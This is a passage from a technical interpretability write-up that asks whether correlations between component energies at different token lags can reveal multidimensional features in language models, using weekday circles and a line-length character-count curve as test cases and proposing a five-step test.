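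A strongly negative coupling is also weaker evidence than a positive one. Two latents that respond to different single words can't both be active on the same token, because a token is only one word. A quarter of latents are tied to small sets of vocabulary entries, so there will be many such pairs, and most will not belong to a common feature. A test at longer lags would not identify the pairs that do, because topic groups pass it too.

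SAEs also divide general concepts unevenly. In feature splitting, one concept becomes several more specific latents. In absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a weekday latent might fire on every weekday except Friday because a Friday latent already covers it. The weekday latent's chance of firing on Friday falls from 1 to 0.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which the specific latents fire with their general parent but rarely with one another. A clustering method might therefore find one parent and several pairs that seem unrelated. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found a more complicated division among latents for calendar years. Some track the last digit, so they fire on every tenth year, while others represent the decade.

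Co-variation can also damage the SAE's dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies a critical level of co-occurrence above which its SAE training algorithm no longer recovers all the features. SAEs may therefore represent the features in a group worse than unrelated features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when a text's meaning is edited, changes in the set of active latents do not track human judgements of how much the meaning changed. Changes in that set over time are therefore an imperfect measure of changes in content.

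Training several dictionaries of different sizes would show which groups depend on the choice of dictionary. Different sets of latents can cover the same shape equally well, so the comparison should be between the subspaces the groups span, not between individual latents. This comparison is untried for groups found from token order. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues see grouping latents after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the co-activation signal.

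### Content that attention carries forward

Because a transformer copies information between positions, a correlation across tokens may reflect the model's computation, not something that persists in the text.

Bhalla and colleagues saw signs of this with their T-SAE. They joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Most of the strongest latents switched at the boundaries, but some kept firing in later, unrelated text, and they suggest that the model may retain past context. This also complicates the control in which Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different documents. If earlier sentences influence the activations of later ones, the control overstates how much persistence remains without a common subject.

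Copying can also link two different features. Suppose attention copies information about each token to the next position and writes it in a different direction of the residual stream. A latent for "this word is Monday" would then be followed one token later by a latent for "the previous word was Monday", and their lag-one correlation would be close to 1. A test that groups latents by lagged correlation would combine them, even though they have different meanings.

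Two existing methods could help measure copying, though neither has been tried for this purpose. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) learns a rank-limited linear map from the residual vector at one layer and position to a feature at a later layer. If we fitted the map across token positions, we could use it to predict a feature from earlier vectors, subtract the prediction, and test whether the remainder still co-varies. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) looks for the directions used in induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. It uses only the weights of the attention heads, so the topics of a text cannot influence the result. Removing these directions before measuring correlations would show how much induction contributes.

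Neither method can remove copying completely without removing persistence too, because one token position in a transformer can influence another only through attention. If the word "Tuesday" occurs once and the next fifty tokens do not mention it, the model can represent the day at those tokens only by copying it forward. We can still ask whether attention moves two components as one unit. If the same attention heads always carry both together, that would favour a shared subspace. This test is also untried.

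### Shared topic

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues distinguish latents that fire together because they represent the same structure from latents whose concepts tend to appear in the same texts. Luo and colleagues' topic groups show that the second kind of association can last a long time. It also has the same sign and much the same timing as the association within a real group. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) uses such clusters to find topics, calling latents "topic atoms" and merging those that respond to similar words.

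One control is to hold the broad subject fixed. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) first selects the latents relevant to one domain, then counts which occur together in the sentences, paragraphs and chapters of a textbook. Comparing co-occurrence across these scales could help group latents, though this is untried. If two latents each appear in 30% of a chapter's sentences, they would appear together in 9% by chance. A rate near 9% would mean the chapter's subject explains the association, while 25% would mean something more specific links them. But this link could be a narrower topic, such as the paragraph's subject.

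The Ising model offers another control because each coupling measures the association between two latents with the others held fixed. Suppose a topic is present on 10% of tokens, and two unrelated latents each fire on half of those tokens and on 1% of the others. If no latent marks the topic, their coupling is 0.75, which looks like a real link. If a third latent fires exactly when the topic is present, the coupling falls to 0. The method therefore removes a topic's effect only if the dictionary represents that topic well. Conditioning can also hide a real link between two latents if a near-duplicate of one accounts for most of their association.

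A more direct test checks whether the two energies trade off while both components are present. The same test distinguished the circle from the gated pair. Because the budget affects latent activities, the test would have to use projections instead. It has not been tried on language models, and it misses features whose content stays the same while they are present.

A feature whose two coordinates are independent while it is present has the same statistics as two unrelated features that share a topic, so more data cannot distinguish them. Engels and colleagues count such a feature as reducible. A model could still use its two coordinates together, but their co-variation would not show it.

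### Tokens as a clock

Video researchers could separate slow content from fast detail by comparing frames close enough together that the scene had barely changed. For a signal that varies smoothly, halving the time between frames cuts the mean squared change to about a quarter. With text we can lengthen the lag, but we can't make it shorter than one token.

Nothing ensures that neighbouring tokens have similar states, either. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) studied a large subspace of the residual stream that strongly affects what a model generates. Between 30% and 82% of it, depending on the model, was a stable average over time. But replacing the subspace's current value with its value one token earlier changed the generated text at the first token in all ten models. By contrast, a video frame that is 40 ms out of date would usually go unnoticed,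 though the comparison is somewhat unfair because a small change in activations can be enough to change a generated token. The replacement result still shows that the changing part of the state matters at every step.

Lubana and colleagues measured how much the path of a model's activations winds as the model reads a story, with higher scores for more winding paths. For one story, the raw activations scored 76.9 and the predictable part from TFA scored 2.8. These numbers are only a rough guide because they come from a three-dimensional map that distorts distances. Still, the activations do not move smoothly from token to token, and TFA's path is smooth partly because TFA averages over earlier tokens.

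Tokens also don't mark equal intervals. A comma and a word that changes the subject each count as one step, and the same word may be one token in one model and three in another. A lag of five tokens therefore covers different amounts of content in different models, languages and places in a text. Measuring lag in whole words, sentences or conversational turns would make the intervals more even. Weighting each token by how improbable it is under the model might too, but this is untried.

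Changing the unit does not give text the steady motion that made groups visible in video, even in noise. A text can go from Monday to Thursday without passing through the days between, or mention one day and never return to the subject. Repeated and split words dominate co-variation at the shortest lags, and topic dominates it at the longest. A group of latents is easiest to recognise at lags where its content has changed but its subject has not, and many texts may have few such lags.

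## Known multidimensional features as test cases

We can test a temporal criterion on features whose subspaces we already know. Two well-studied examples are the day of the week, which usually appears at a single token, and the number of characters in the current line, which is present at every token and grows steadily.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues clustered SAE latents by decoder direction. They divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. The SAE for Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents, so they used a method there that needed less compute. They linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed links below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They then plotted the activations reconstructed from each cluster on pairs of principal components.

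They used two measures to score each plane of points for irreducibility. The separability index is

*S* = minimum over rotations of *I*(*a*; *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two coordinates after the rotation and *I* is their mutual information. If *S* is near zero, some choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is

*M* = maximum over *v* and *c* of *P*( |*v*·*f* + *c*| < ε × root mean square of (*v*·*f* + *c*) )

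where *f* is a point in the plane, *v* a direction and *c* an offset. This is the largest share of points that fits inside one narrow band. Two features that take turns put many points on one line, which makes *M* high. A multidimensional feature should have a large *S* and a small *M*.

The GPT-2 clusters for days, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 by *S* × (1 − *M*) with ε = 0.1. The researchers had already spotted these clusters by eye, so the ranking mainly shows that the measures work. In Mistral 7B they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found clear circles only for days and months. They do not know whether other multidimensional features are rare or whether their method misses them.

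The circle usually lies in a cluster's second and third principal components, while the first tracks intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 such prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B completed 29. They then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

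Intervening on the plane from the SAE clusters also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it left the new answer's score 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the task. When both layer 8 planes were used at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

### Seven states or a ring

Engels and colleagues also found that "very late on Monday" moved the Monday point towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states.

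Moving activations around the weekday circle at a constant speed in layer 2 changed the model's output little near each weekday and quickly in between. Times of day shifted the points by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those from times of day. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

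Uncertainty between two days moved the point towards the centre of the circle without changing its angle. For prompts evenly balanced between days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43, so the energy (squared radius) fell by 41%. Part of the subspace's energy therefore seems to represent confidence.

The evidence for separate states is inconclusive. The model's scores for the weekday names account for much of the step-like pattern, and low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that an activation occurs naturally.

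The circle still scores as irreducible when it has only seven states. A band with ε = 0.1 holds at most 22% of the points on a uniform ring, and two of the seven, or 29%, when the points are equally common corners of a regular heptagon. The ideal heptagon has a separability index of 1.95 bits, far above zero. Under the strict definition, however, seven exact points would count as a mixture, because a line through two of them contains only part of the distribution.

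Gupta and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculation. Circular geometry alone is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the subspace as a unit.

### A character count along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute the number of characters since the last newline. The researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

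Ten latents track the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two latents are active at once. When the layer 2 activations are averaged at each count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95% of their variance.

A linear probe after layer 1 can also predict the count well from a single direction. It explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, which leaves a typical error of about four characters if all line widths are equally common. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, had an error of about five. The single probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model stores the count in one direction.

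Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. First, 150 distinguishable positions along a line would need either very long vectors or very small gaps. Second, a curve in several dimensions can be rotated. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the head respond when the line is about to end. With a one-dimensional count, the same comparison would produce a product that keeps growing with the count.

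Removing the count's subspace at an early layer raised the model's loss sharply only where the next token was a newline. Changing the count within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke a line in a test prompt.

Claude's weights are not public, so an outside test would need another model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that some SAE latents in open models also rise and fall in activity with position in the line. It also reports that model size alone does not determine how well a model places newlines. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the original work using open models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

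### What the criterion should find

The following predictions are inferences from these two descriptions, not measurements.

Temporal coherence provides little evidence for grouping the two coordinates of the weekday circle, because weekday names rarely occur near each other. Suppose weekday names make up 0.1% of tokens, and each nearby token after a weekday name has a 1% chance of being one too. A million tokens then contain about ten pairs of weekday names at any given lag. If the day changes at random between mentions, the energies of the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.33 within a token but only 0.006 at later lags. Even this small correlation comes mostly from texts that mention many dates, so latents for months or clock times would share it.

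Other content in the same plane makes the signal even harder to detect. We estimate from Gupta and colleagues' measurements on web text that context adds about 37% as much energy to the weekday plane as the weekday itself does. If context affects other tokens equally, it adds this energy on every token, while the weekday is present on only one token in a thousand.

The character count is present at every token and changes with each one. Suppose that its curve makes one loop per 80-character line, and that tokens average five characters with a standard deviation of 2.5. The point on the curve then moves about 22.5° per token. After four tokens it has moved a quarter of the way around the loop, and the energy in one coordinate has shifted to the other, as it does between filters A and B of the drifting pattern.

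The table gives the correlation between the energies of two coordinates, with and without context that adds 37% extra energy.

| Lag in tokens | Count alone | Count with context | Weekday alone | Weekday with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| 1 | −0.65 | −0.15 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |

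With a million tokens, the sampling error is about 0.001, so the count would be easy to detect even with context, but the lagged weekday signal would be far too small to detect. The real count would give weaker correlations than those in the table, because its curve is not a closed circle and the point jumps at every newline.

SAE latents would filter out much of the context, but each latent would cover only a single day. A million tokens would contain about 160 pairs of weekdays within 16 tokens of each other, or roughly three for each ordered combination of days. More text would provide more pairs but would not separate the weekdays from other latents about dates. Timetables and diaries, where days follow one another in order, would give a stronger signal, but we would already have to know about the feature to choose them.

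Weekday information can also persist after the weekday's own token. Gupta and colleagues found the points still arranged by day at the full stop that ends the sentence. But the day does not change between those two tokens, so no energy moves between the two coordinates and they look like a single persistent direction.

Whether the criterion detects the count depends on which statistic it uses. The count's total energy is nearly constant, so a method that looks for groups whose energy rises and falls together would miss it. The bubbles model would score higher with the two coordinates in separate groups, because pooling them removes nearly all variation in energy. Comparing correlations across lags would reveal the group. Joint block diagonalisation might also reveal it, because the count always moves in the same direction within a line, so the asymmetric part of its covariance does not cancel.

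In text with a fixed line width, the character count is also confounded with the number of characters remaining, which is the width minus the count. Claude represents the two quantities separately, but a temporal criterion could merge them because they change together exactly. Mixing documents with different line widths would help to separate them.

### A test

The test would run on an open model that handles newlines well, using ordinary text and text wrapped at many widths. It would have five steps:

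1. Choose components. Projecting the residual stream onto SAE decoder directions would allow a direct comparison with earlier clustering. Independent component analysis would show whether the result depends on the SAE, and *ICA Lens* (2026) describes a complete workflow for applying it to language models.
2. Compute the correlation between the energies of every pair of components at lags from 0 to about 32 tokens, with the controls from the previous section.
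3. Score each pair by its highest correlation at a later lag minus its correlation within a token, and cluster the components by that score. In the idealised case with context, the character count would score 0.38. The gated pair of unrelated features would score −0.06, and the weekday pair without context about −0.32.
4. Measure the separability and mixture indices of each group on new text. This should remove pairs of features that take turns, which also score highly in step 3.
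5. Intervene on each group as a whole, on the best single direction within it, and on a random subspace of the same size.

Step 5 should use the same direction for every change of value, because some direction always connects any two points. On the weekday circle, if Monday is at 0°, or (1, 0), then Thursday is at 154°, or (−0.90, 0.43). Changing only Monday's first coordinate to match Thursday's gives (−0.90, 0), which is at 180°, halfway between Thursday and Friday, so reaching Thursday requires changing both coordinates. For a real two-dimensional feature, the whole-group intervention should therefore work for all pairs of values, while any single direction should fail for many of them.

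This resembles an alternative definition that Engels and colleagues give in an appendix. A subspace qualifies if replacing that part of one prompt's activation with the same part from another always produces the other prompt's answer, and no smaller subspace does so. They did not adopt it as their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts. The same limit applies here, since a newly discovered group may not have clear answers to check, as weekday arithmetic and newlines do.

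Two unrelated features could also need a joint intervention if an answer depends on both. The test should therefore check whether the effect of changing both coordinates equals the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. If they are equal, that would suggest two independent features.

An artificial case could reveal problems with the method before anyone applies it to a real model. In the transformer that Cagnetta and Acevedo trained on artificial sentences, each hidden symbol has 32 possible values, so a symbol's code can fill up to 31 dimensions. The symbol's value stays fixed for as long as the network encodes it, so the score in step 3 might miss the symbol. The size of that failure would indicate how many real features the method overlooks.

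### Comparison with simpler methods

The temporal criterion is useful only if it finds groups that simpler methods miss, or rejects false groups that they accept. All methods should use the same components and clustering algorithm. The expected results for SAE latents are:

| Method | Weekdays | Character count |
|---|---|---|
| Similar decoder directions | Should succeed, as in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B | Should link neighbouring ranges |
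| Firing on the same token | Should fail if each latent covers one day | Should link neighbouring ranges |
| Lagged energy correlation | Should mostly fail | Should succeed |

Decoder similarity is probably the strongest competing criterion for identifying known circles, although it did worse than co-activation in the test by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues and better in the test by Luo and colleagues.

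Same-token co-activation may be enough to group the character-count latents. If one latent covers counts from 35 to 55 and the next from 45 to 65, they share 10 of the 30 counts they cover together, a Jaccard similarity of one third. Linking such neighbours would connect all ten latents in a chain. Engels and colleagues suggest clustering by the larger of cosine and Jaccard similarity, which would probably find both known features without using token order.

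Other methods also ignore token order. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) groups latents by their interactions in an autoencoder's weights, and *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into local regions with a few directions each. If these methods recover the same groups, lagged correlations would add little beyond describing how the feature changes through the text.

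A limited search of arXiv, covering work up to December 2026, found no paper that groups residual stream components by lagged energy correlation. The search did not include forums or blogs, so an informal attempt may exist. The closest work is Luo and colleagues' co-activation groups, which do not use energies or separate the lags.
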